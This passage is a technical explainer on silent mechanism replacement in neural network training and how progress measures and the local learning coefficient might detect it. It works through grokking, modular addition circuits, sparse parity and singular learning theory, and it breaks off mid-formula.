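# Detecting silent mechanism replacement with progress measures and the learning coefficient

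## How can a network change its method while its loss stays flat?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers choose an architecture and training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the network's answers. Nobody writes the method the network uses to do a task, but researchers who examine a trained network sometimes find a recognisable algorithm inside it. When they examine the same network at several points in its training, they sometimes find that one algorithm has replaced another. Silent mechanism replacement is a change of this kind that does not show in the loss, the number developers watch most closely during training.

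Researchers have two main kinds of tool that might detect such a change. Progress measures are computed from a network's internals, usually by someone who already knows which algorithm to look for. The local learning coefficient describes the loss landscape around the current weights and can be computed without that knowledge.

### Loss, checkpoints and circuits

The loss is the network's average prediction error. For a single example the usual formula is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. This is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Each training step makes a small change to the weights, calculated to lower the loss on a batch of examples. The loss curve plots the average loss against training time. Developers usually draw one curve for the training data and another for test data, which the training procedure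 never uses. They also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that researchers can later study the network as it was at those points.

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and components called MLPs transform each token's numbers separately. Both add their outputs to these lists, and the network computes its prediction from the totals.

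*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, uses "mechanism" for the organisation of internal activity that produces a behaviour, and "circuit" for the subgraph of components and connections that describes it. Here a mechanism means the algorithm together with the circuit that carries it out. The standard example is the induction head, which *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes as a copying algorithm built from at least two attention heads. One head records, at each position, which token came just before. The other looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so after one mention of "Marie Curie", a second "Marie" leads to the prediction "Curie".

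We can test whether the network really works this way by editing it. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) counts an explanation as mechanistic only if changing the internal variables in the explanation changes the behaviour as predicted. By this standard, two networks can give the same answers through different mechanisms.

Silent mechanism replacement happens when a network switches from one mechanism to another for the same task between two checkpoints, while the loss stays flat or keeps falling smoothly. The definition leaves some doubt about what counts as a different mechanism. According to the literature review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia, a family of openly published language models, and found that individual components came and went while the overall algorithm stayed the same.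 A change of algorithm is more serious, because only a new algorithm gives a reason to expect new behaviour.

### Three ways to keep the curve flat

In the simplest case, both mechanisms fit the data equally well, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the loss. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) works this out for modular addition (addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face). With a modulus of 7, there are 49 possible pairs of inputs. One network could store a separate set of answer scores for each pair, like a lookup table, while another could apply a single rule to all of them. The two networks can make identical predictions, with the same confidence in every answer, but respond differently to interference. Changing one table entry affects only that pair, while changing the rule affects all 49.

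Lžičař measures that difference by counting the independent ways in which small changes can move the predictions. Each input has p possible answers, each with a score, but adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so there are p − 1 free directions. The lookup table has these for each of its p² inputs, so its count is p²(p − 1). The shared rule reuses one set of scores for every input, so its count is p − 1. For a modulus of 7, the counts are 294 and 6. The count can't be used to tell which method a trained network has adopted, because someone has to propose a mechanism before computing it, and in Lžičař's own check, networks with random weights already had the same counts as trained ones.

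Training can keep changing the weights even when two mechanisms have the same loss. Each step uses a different batch, so the weights jitter, and when they can move in some directions without changing the loss (a property called degeneracy), they can drift a long way. Many training procedures also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This favors a mechanism that does the same job with smaller weights, even if its prediction error is no lower.

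A switch can also stay hidden because the two mechanisms overlap, the new one growing while the old one fades. The additive design of the transformer makes this easy. Take a task with 97 possible answers, and suppose the network gives every wrong answer a score of 0 and the right answer a score of m. After the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the loss is ln(1 + 96e^−m). Now let two mechanisms each contribute part of m:

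| Moment in training | Old mechanism adds | New mechanism adds | Loss | Loss with the old mechanism removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 0 | 0.004 | 4.57 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| After | 0 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The loss stays constant even though the network has completely switched methods. The last column does change, but computing it requires knowing which part of the network to remove. In real networks, the two contributions need not sum to a constant, but training tends to correct small deviations because any dip in the total raises the loss. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers developed a general method for modular addition while memorised answers were still present, and that weight decay later removed the memorised part. Barez and colleagues also describe experiments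 on synthetic data in which in-context learning, the use of examples in the prompt, appeared and then gave way to answers stored in the weights while the training loss kept falling.

Dilution can also hide a switch, because a change that affects only a small share of the data may barely move the average loss. Suppose a language model makes 10,000 predictions, and in 100 of them it has to choose a verb whose subject is several words back, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The old mechanism matches the verb to the nearest noun, while the new one matches it to its actual subject. The switch cuts the loss on those 100 predictions from 4.00 to 1.00, while the loss on the other 9,900 stays at 2.00. The average loss is (9,900 × 2.00 + 100 × 4.00) / 10,000 = 2.02 before the switch and 1.99 after it.

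That is a drop of 1.5%. If single predictions scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 2.5, the average over a fresh batch of 10,000 scatters by 2.5/√10,000 = 0.025, which is nearly as large as the drop. Measuring on a fixed test set removes the sampling noise, but the drop still looks like any other small improvement. If the new mechanism also raised the loss by 3.00 on 100 other predictions, the average would not move at all. And if a hundred such switches, each on its own 1% of the data, happened at scattered times, the average would fall from 4.00 to 1.00 in what looked like one long, gentle slope.

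There is evidence that such events occur in real training. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers and recorded the loss on each of 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps. They split each change in loss into parts due to movement along particular directions in weight space, then grouped tokens whose losses changed along a direction at similar times. Grouping tokens by their plain loss curves instead recovered the digit's position (units, tens and so on) but not the skill of carrying a one. About 51% of the tokens in the best of those groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group found with the split. After the average loss flattened at around step 1,000, 35.5% of the groups found with the split still showed a sudden change, while none of the groups found from plain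 loss did.

This experiment shows a network acquiring a skill, but it does not establish that one method replaced another. It does show that a flat average loss is weak evidence that a network isn't changing. The same researchers found partial cancellation in a small model trained on Wikipedia. Along some directions, the loss on appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them) fell while the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, rose, though the falls were generally larger.

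### Why a tie in the loss is not a tie in behaviour

It matters which mechanism a network uses because two mechanisms can have the same loss on the data at hand and still give different outputs on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give a clear example in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. On test sentences like those in training, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

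McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs built to defeat shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. That rule fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", since neither implies the other. On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises later work which found that sorting the copies by their results on such word-overlap pairs gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by which region of low loss their weights occupy. The difference was therefore visible in the geometry of the loss landscape, though not in the ordinary test score.

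Those were a hundred separate runs, and no single copy of BERT changed its method partway. The worry about silent replacement is that a single run could move from the better group to the worse one between two checkpoints. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports experiments that come closer to that. Small transformers first learn counting tasks with the intermediate steps written out. The training examples then drop those steps a few tokens at a time, so the network has to do them internally. In two runs, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs got steadily worse as more steps disappeared, and across many seeds (random starting points), success on familiar inputs did not guarantee success on unfamiliar ones. However, the experimenters changed the training data on purpose, so the change in these networks had an obvious cause.

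Safety test results can become outdated if a model keeps learning after its evaluation. Barez and colleagues point out that the evaluation then describes an earlier version of the model, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour may have changed without affecting measured performance.

### What a detector has to do

A useful detector has to respond when a mechanism changes. To test this, researchers need cases where they have independently identified the mechanisms before and after the change by examining the network.

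A detector also has to avoid flagging a change when the mechanism has stayed the same. This is difficult because weights keep changing throughout training. Barez and colleagues note that the internal directions a network uses to represent concepts keep drifting after their meaning has settled, and that this drift can produce false positives when researchers compare two checkpoints. The Pythia result could mislead a detector in a similar way, since components trade places while the algorithm persists. Lžičař's count has the kind of invariance a detector needs here, because it stays the same when weights that do nothing are added or weights that do something are duplicated.

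A detector should also give its signal before the new behaviour appears, or at least before anyone relies on the model. The evidence for such early warning is weak. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all of it is retrospective, meaning that researchers analysed the finished mechanism, built a measure from it and applied that measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training. The detector should identify what changed as well, because if it gives only a training step, researchers still have to search the whole network.

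Prior knowledge of the mechanism makes some of these requirements much easier to meet. A progress measure usually starts from a known mechanism, as it did in Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition, so a rise in the measure identifies the mechanism that is forming. However, it can't detect a mechanism nobody has described. Out-of-distribution tests, such as the swapped sentences that McCoy and colleagues used, share this weakness because their designer has to guess where the old and new methods would give different answers. The local learning coefficient requires no such guess, but a change in it shows only that the landscape around the weights is different, and someone still has to find out why. Researchers have narrowed it to single attention heads, which helps locate a change, but according to Barez and colleagues this takes a lot of compute and has so far worked only on toy models.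 The method of Kangaslahti and colleagues falls between these approaches. Nobody has to list the skills beforehand, but people interpret the groups afterwards, and the method depends on very frequent checkpoints.

### Grokking, the standard test case

Most of the work on these detectors starts from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises to unseen data only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first described it in two-layer transformers that learned small tables of operations. In their best-known example, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 reached close to perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language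 and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in models as simple as linear regression. Grokking is a convenient test because the runs take little compute, the experimenter can list every possible input, and in modular addition researchers know in detail which method the network ends up with. It is too easy in one respect, because the change is hidden only on the training curve. Anyone who also plots the test curve sees the jump when it comes, so a detector is useful here only if it gives warning during the long plateau. Detectors that succeed here would also have to work on much larger systems, and Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings transfer to the pretraining of large language models, which differs in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data.

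## How do progress measures expose a circuit forming behind a flat loss?

During a grokking plateau, the test curve barely moves for thousands of steps. A progress measure can work only if something inside the network changes steadily while the loss stays flat. If training were a random search for a good solution, nothing would build up during the plateau for a measure to detect. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) proves that steady change does occur in a problem simple enough to analyse.

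### A plateau with provable progress

In the sparse parity problem, each input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k positions matter. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. A predictor that uses two correct positions and one wrong one matches the label exactly half the time, so accuracy doesn't reveal partial progress. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this problem, from single neurons to small transformers, and almost all showed a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in error.

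The timing of the drops is hard to reconcile with random search. A random search would finish early on some runs, but none of a million trials succeeded near the start. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even with different training batches. Widening the network stopped helping beyond a certain size, whereas extra parallel guesses should keep speeding up a random search.

Barak and colleagues explain the drops by showing that the first gradient already contains a weak signal about which inputs matter. Suppose there are five inputs, each 1 or −1, the label is x₁x₂, and a neuron whose weights all start at 1 switches on when the inputs sum to more than zero. With a loss that rewards agreement with the label, the push on weight i is the average of label × xᵢ, counting inputs that leave the neuron off as zero. For weight 1, label × x₁ equals x₂, because x₁ squared is 1, and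 the average is 0.1875. Weight 2 gets the same push. For weight 3, the product is x₁x₂x₃, and the average is −0.0625. One averaged step therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers each of the other three by a third as much. Barak and colleagues call this kind of difference a Fourier gap. For this kind of neuron, the gap shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the number of inputs and k is the number that determine the label. With many inputs and small batches, noise therefore hides the signal in any single step, but the signal still accumulates over many steps.

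A two-layer network provably learns the parity to any desired accuracy if it starts from suitable weights and trains on large enough batches. The batches have to grow like n^k, and at that size the right positions stand out after a single step. The analysis of the long plateau uses an idealised network that multiplies k sums, each over its own block of inputs. When k is at least 3 and training follows a continuous form of gradient descent, this network's error stays above 49% for almost all of the training time. With k = 4, the share of training time after the plateau shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

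In the parity experiments, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training climbed gradually through the plateau, and it behaved differently in a network trained on noise. Computing this measure doesn't require knowing the hidden positions. But a rise doesn't identify what the network is learning, and weights drifting in directions that don't affect the loss would also raise it. The parity networks also went from guessing to knowing the answer without an earlier method to replace, so the plateau hid a mechanism forming rather than one mechanism replacing another.

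### Addition as rotation

The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues did have an earlier method, because it memorised its training examples first. They also worked in the opposite order from Barak and colleagues: they took the finished network apart and built their measures from what they found. It was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, and its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, for 40,000 epochs with strong weight decay. (An epoch is one pass over the training data, here a single step.)

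The trained network represents each number as an angle and adds numbers by adding their angles. The sum wraps around at the modulus because a full turn returns to the start. With a modulus of 7, each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4°. Then 5 + 4 gives 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2.

The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of an angle, so it has to add two numbers by combining these values. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°, and the matching identity for the sine gives 0.97. The output layer then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total angle, so the right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less.

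At a single speed of rotation, the neighbours of the right answer come uncomfortably close. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several speeds, called frequencies, and adds the scores. For 5 + 4 modulo 7:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
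| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer's lead over its nearest rival grows from 0.38 to 1.60. This matters a lot with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency may barely separate the right answer from a wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would total 1.40.

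They checked this account by editing the network. When they removed the ten directions that carry the key frequencies out of the MLP, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. When they kept only the key frequencies in the output scores, the test loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these edits into measures they could apply to any checkpoint. They recorded the network's 113 output scores, one for each candidate answer, for all 12,769 pairs. The scores for each answer form a 113-by-113 grid, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves.

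The restricted loss keeps only the constant and the waves that depend on a + b at the key frequencies, and sets every other wave to zero. It measures how well the network would do by rotation alone. The excluded loss removes only the key waves and is measured on the training pairs. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern, so they should spread thinly over all the waves, and deleting a few should hardly affect them. The excluded loss should therefore stay low while the network relies on memory and rise as the network shifts to rotation. In the idealised hand-over tabulated earlier, the loss with the old mechanism removed corresponds to the restricted loss. The excluded loss would move the opposite way, rising from 0.004 to 4.57.

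In the main run, the curves split training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

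Circuit formation closely fits the definition of silent mechanism replacement. Over 8,000 epochs, the network shifted from recalling the answers for the training pairs to computing them, but neither the training loss nor the test loss showed the change.

Test accuracy jumps late because the network adds together the scores from memorisation and rotation. On a training pair both raise the right answer's score, but on an unseen pair memorisation contributes noise. If rotation adds 4 to the right answer while leftover memorisation adds 6 to a wrong one, the network gets the pair wrong. Once rotation adds 5 and memorisation only 3, it gets the pair right. Because each pair is either right or wrong, a gradual change in these scores can flip many pairs within a short stretch of training. Nanda and colleagues found support for this when they kept only the key frequencies at earlier checkpoints and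 saw that the network could already generalise before it had removed the noise.

Weight decay drives the switch from memorisation to the generalising circuit. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and then dropped sharply during cleanup. In a run without weight decay, the network never grokked and the excluded loss did not rise. Runs with four more seeds went through the same phases. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in all of them, but the timing of the later phases varied.

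### A plateau well above zero

In that experiment the training loss was flat because it was already close to zero. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, asked whether features can also evolve while the training loss is flat but clearly above zero. This is possible because the loss measures confidence as well as correctness. For example, a network that chooses among 31 answers, gives the right one a probability of 23% and splits the rest evenly is always correct, but its loss is 1.47.

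They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using an optimiser that takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights kept moving on the plateau. They tracked the hidden layer with two measures that don't require a list of key frequencies.

The Fourier fraction is the share of the hidden neurons' variation that depends only on a + b. The calculation runs all the pairs through the network, averages each neuron's activity over the pairs with the same sum, and divides the variance of those averages by the total variance. A neuron that fires exactly when a + b wraps round to 0 scores 1, while one that fires exactly when a is 0 scores 0, because every sum occurs equally often among the pairs where a is 0.

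The other measure tests whether the hidden features are already good enough to generalise. They fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), using only the training pairs, and scored it on held-out pairs. They never put this layer into the network, so it did not affect training.

The window examined, updates 4,500 to 12,000, was fixed before the 20 reported runs were drawn. In every run, the network classified all 768 training pairs correctly throughout the window, and its training loss, around 1.5, varied by less than 8%. Held-out accuracy, however, rose from zero to between 92% and 98%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. The refitted readout was first measured at 90% accuracy at update 6,500, while the network's own output layer first reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

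Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved two theorems about such windows. One covers primes p of at least 101 and trains the network on the pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p. From certain constructed starting weights, the network gets every training pair right while its loss stays within 0.0201 of ln p, the loss of uniform guessing. Its accuracy on held-out pairs is 0 at some early steps and 1 at some later ones, and the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998. The mechanism in the proof resembles the cleanup phase, in that a core of neurons encodes the right answers from the start, and held-out accuracy rises once weight decay has shrunk other neurons that push unseen pairs towards wrong answers.

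The other theorem replaces the special training set with a random one that includes each pair with probability 4/5. The loss can now be near any positive level, however small, and varies by less than 10%. For large enough primes, with probability at least 1 − 2/√p, the refitted readout is accurate from the first update, while the network recovers only at the end of the window. The Fourier fraction rises at every step.

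Both theorems start from constructed weights, and nobody has proved that training from ordinary random weights leads to them. They also need very large networks. At p = 101, the first construction needs at least 515,302 hidden neurons, while the experiments used 512. The experiments start from random weights but depend on careful tuning. With three to five hidden layers, 117 of 120 runs at p = 31 met a joint criterion set in advance. No run of the same recipe met it at p = 23 or with a different optimiser. So a plateau at positive loss can conceal a switch of mechanism, but these results don't show how often it does in ordinary training.

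### Reading the steps of a textbook algorithm

Modular addition is one task with one well-studied solution. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for partly built circuits in ten algorithmic tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, breadth-first search on a graph, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Each of their 18,544 training runs used any given example at most once, which rules out the memorisation stage of grokking. In six of the tasks, the best loss for a given amount of compute stayed flat or fell slowly as compute increased, then dropped sharply. Loss curves from single training runs had the same shape.

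Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read quantities such as the carry bit in addition from a network's activations. They took these quantities from the standard algorithm for each task and compared every probe with the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. On addition, multiplication and the largest-sum problem, probes at the early positions of the sequence beat this baseline before the task loss began to drop. Naidu and colleagues call the features these probes detect "quiet features". They suggest that the features hardly reduce the loss at first because the tasks are all-or-nothing, so the output is still wrong when only a few carry bits are correct. The loss drops once the remaining pieces are in place.

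A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so they also tested what happens when that information is removed. They moved each activation to the nearest point on the probe's decision boundary, where its output is 0. For a probe with weights w and offset b, this replaces an activation x with x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²)w. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the probe's output is 10. The edited activation is (0.8, −0.6), which gives an output of 0.

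Compared with removing a random direction, removing the carry from addition lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points for 16-bit numbers, 50 for 32-bit and 75 for 64-bit. Removing the queue from breadth-first search lowered it by 44 points. Removing another addition feature, the next bit of the first number, had erratic effects, with no drop in accuracy at 16 bits, a 93-point drop at 32 and a 6-point drop at 64.

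These edits are weaker evidence about the plateau than they may seem. Naidu and colleagues report in an extended version (2025) that the addition networks had a test loss below 10⁻⁹ before editing, so they had already learned the task. The edits show that the finished network depends on the carry, but not that its mechanism grew out of the early carry feature. It may not have, because the probe's loss for many quiet features fell before the transition and rose again afterwards, though it stayed below the random baseline. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may be learning alternative representations, but did not investigate this further. If they are right, a second change took place after the task loss had already dropped.

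### When nobody knows the finished circuit

Most of these measures require someone to have worked out the network's final mechanism beforehand, which is why Barez and colleagues call nearly all the early-warning evidence retrospective. That knowledge can be specific to a single training run. Of Nanda and colleagues' other seeds, one ended up using frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53, none of which the main run used. Anyone who applied the main run's restricted loss to those networks would delete every wave that mattered and conclude that no rotation circuit was forming.

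Nanda and colleagues computed the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 distinct frequencies, took the highest value, and got much the same curves. This is a partial remedy because it can be run on a new network before training finishes, but it still assumes that the new method works in waves and requires choosing the right place to look for them. The networks they trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons) instead of weight decay learned the task almost perfectly, but their input layers did not concentrate on a few frequencies. A measure of this concentration, which rose sharply during cleanup in the main run, would have stayed low in the dropout networks.

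Another limitation of the restricted and excluded losses is that they are computed from the network's output scores, so two circuits that give the same scores on every pair get the same values. They would not distinguish Lžičař's lookup table from the shared rule, because the two make identical predictions. The losses reveal the switch from memorisation to rotation because the Fourier transform includes unseen pairs, where memorised answers are wrong. A measure has to use the activations or weights to distinguish two methods that both generalise perfectly.

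The less a measure presupposes, the less it tells its user:

| Measure | What the user must know beforehand | What a rise or fall leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | The frequencies of the finished circuit | Which of several circuits produces those waves |
| Highest excluded loss over all frequencies | That the method uses waves in a + b | The same |
| Linear probe | An intermediate step the method should compute | Whether the network uses that step |
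| Fourier fraction | The rule that defines the task | Whether the output layer can use the features |
| Refitted readout | Correct answers for held-out examples | Which method the features support |
| Largest weight change | Nothing about the task | What is changing, and whether it matters |

The refitted readout looks like the best compromise, since it needs no theory of the circuit. It did well in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's 20 runs, which come closer than the other experiments to a forward-looking test because they had settled the measures and the window in advance. (They had chosen the window with the help of held-out accuracy on earlier development runs.)

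The refitted readout stopped giving early warning when they moved to transformers. In all 30 runs it reached 50% held-out accuracy after the network did, by a median of 500 to 1,200 updates depending on the setting. They traced the delay to the regression, which weighted all 56 frequencies equally although the network's features carried only 7 to 13 of them. The early warning returned only when they used their understanding of the mechanism to adjust the readout. In ten of those runs, they limited it to the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training pairs, and it then reached 50% before the network every time.

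Other methods, such as Kangaslahti and colleagues' split of the loss, need no theory of the circuit. Barez and colleagues also describe fitting a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that divides a sequence into distinct states, to a collection of training metrics. A change of state marks a point in training worth investigating. Researchers can also check whether the loss rises along the straight line between the weights of two checkpoints. Under one conjecture, such a rise, called a barrier, suggests that the checkpoints use different mechanisms, but the absence of a barrier does not show that they use the same one. Researchers have also tracked the local learning coefficient through grokking, and tested suspected switches by splicing parts of one checkpoint into another.

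Knowing the mechanism is not enough to predict when the test loss will suddenly drop. Nanda and colleagues had identified the right circuit and frequencies, and their excluded loss rose for 8,000 epochs before the test loss moved, but they still had no theory that could predict the timing.

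## What does the learning coefficient measure, and when does the theory predict a switch?

Unlike progress measures, singular learning theory predicts when one solution should replace another. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models with redundant parameters. Its prediction uses the loss and the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how much room there is around a network's weights for other weights that do almost as well. The prediction is a theorem, but it applies to an idealised form of learning and not to the procedure that trains neural networks.

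### Counting the weights that do almost as well

Start from weights at a minimum of the loss and choose a small tolerance ε. Then measure the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As the tolerance tightens, this volume shrinks according to a law:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

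Three simple loss functions show how the law works. If the loss is w², the weights within tolerance fill the interval |w| ≤ √ε, which has length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The loss w₁²w₂² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area within tolerance is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln 1/ε). The power of ε is again 1/2, but the area also has a logarithmic factor, so m is 2.

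| Loss | λ | m | Volume at ε = 0.01 | Volume at ε = 0.0001 | Volume at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.200 | 0.063 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 1.321 | 0.224 | 0.032 |

The tolerance shrinks a hundredfold from each column to the next. Each time, the volume for w² shrinks by a factor of 10 and the volume for w⁴ by a factor of 3.2. For w₁²w₂² the factor is 5.9 and then 7.1, rising slowly towards 10. Estimating λ from the w₁²w₂² volumes would therefore give too low a value, even at a tolerance of one in a million.

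When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, their contributions to λ add up. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, count 1/2 for a direction in which the loss rises quadratically, 1/4 for one in which it rises as a fourth power, and 0 for one that has no effect. In an ordinary statistical model, every parameter has its own detectable effect, so the loss near the best fit curves upwards quadratically in all d directions. The width of the low-loss region shrinks like √ε in each direction, so its volume shrinks like ε^(d/2). λ is therefore d/2, and the LLC gives no information beyond the parameter count.

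A neural network has a lower LLC than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters because many changes to its weights leave its outputs unchanged. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the right answer is x, and the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged, so the minima form a curve, and only the direction across it adds to the LLC. The LLC is 1/2, compared with 1 for an ordinary model with two parameters. If the right answer is always 0, the loss is a²b², and the minima form a cross along the two axes. Larger networks have similar redundancies throughout, and some exist only at particular solutions. For instance, if a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can change without affecting the network's output. The same network can therefore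 have a high LLC at one solution and a low one at another.

Most loss landscapes are not simple sums, so Watanabe's method changes coordinates to turn the loss, patch by patch, into a product of powers such as u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂). Each coordinate then gives a value (h + 1)/(2k), where h accounts for the stretching from the change of coordinates. The smallest value is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. The loss w₁²w₂² is already a product, so h is 0. Both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 again. For w₁²w₂⁴, the values are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4.

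A solution with a low LLC, which researchers often call "simple", is simple only relative to the network in question. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a single-weight model that computes w⁸ times the identity function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The identity function has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table has 1/16, so the lookup table counts as simpler. They call the example contrived, because a real network's weights define its algorithm rather than just mixing ready-made ones. Still, it means that a falling LLC alone can't prove that a network has moved from memorised answers to a rule.

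### What curvature misses

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is a more familiar way to describe a loss landscape. Its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and its rank is the number of directions with nonzero curvature.

Changing the scale of the loss or the units of a weight changes the Hessian trace but not the LLC. For example, the trace is 2 for the loss w² and 200 for 100w², but the LLC is 1/2 for both. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

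Minima with different LLCs can also have the same Hessian trace and rank. Suppose a model has two weights. If its loss is w₁², so that the second weight has no effect, the LLC is 1/2. If its loss is w₁² + w₂⁴, the LLC is 3/4. In both cases, the Hessian at the minimum has a trace of 2 and a rank of 1. The losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ have LLCs of 1/2 and 1/4 at the origin, where both Hessians are zero, so no statistic computed from the Hessian there could separate them.

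These differences matter because degeneracy affects a solution's complexity far more than curvature does. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives the message length needed to transmit a data set with the help of a model. Beyond an unavoidable minimum, the length grows as λ ln n, where n is the number of examples. Curvature changes only a constant term, though this can matter when data are limited. For example, at a tolerance of 0.01, the interval of acceptable w has length 0.002 for the loss 10,000w² and 0.2 for w², although both losses have the same LLC.

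### When more data favours a different solution

Singular learning theory concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior probability for each setting and multiplies it by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss on n examples. Rescaling these products to add up to 1 gives the posterior.

A region of weights can hold a lot of posterior probability because its best loss is low or because it contains many settings that are nearly as good. Settings whose loss exceeds the region's minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, and those within about 1/n of it count nearly in full. The region's total is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × V(1/n), where L is now the loss at the minimum. Substituting the volume law and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

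F = nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + constant

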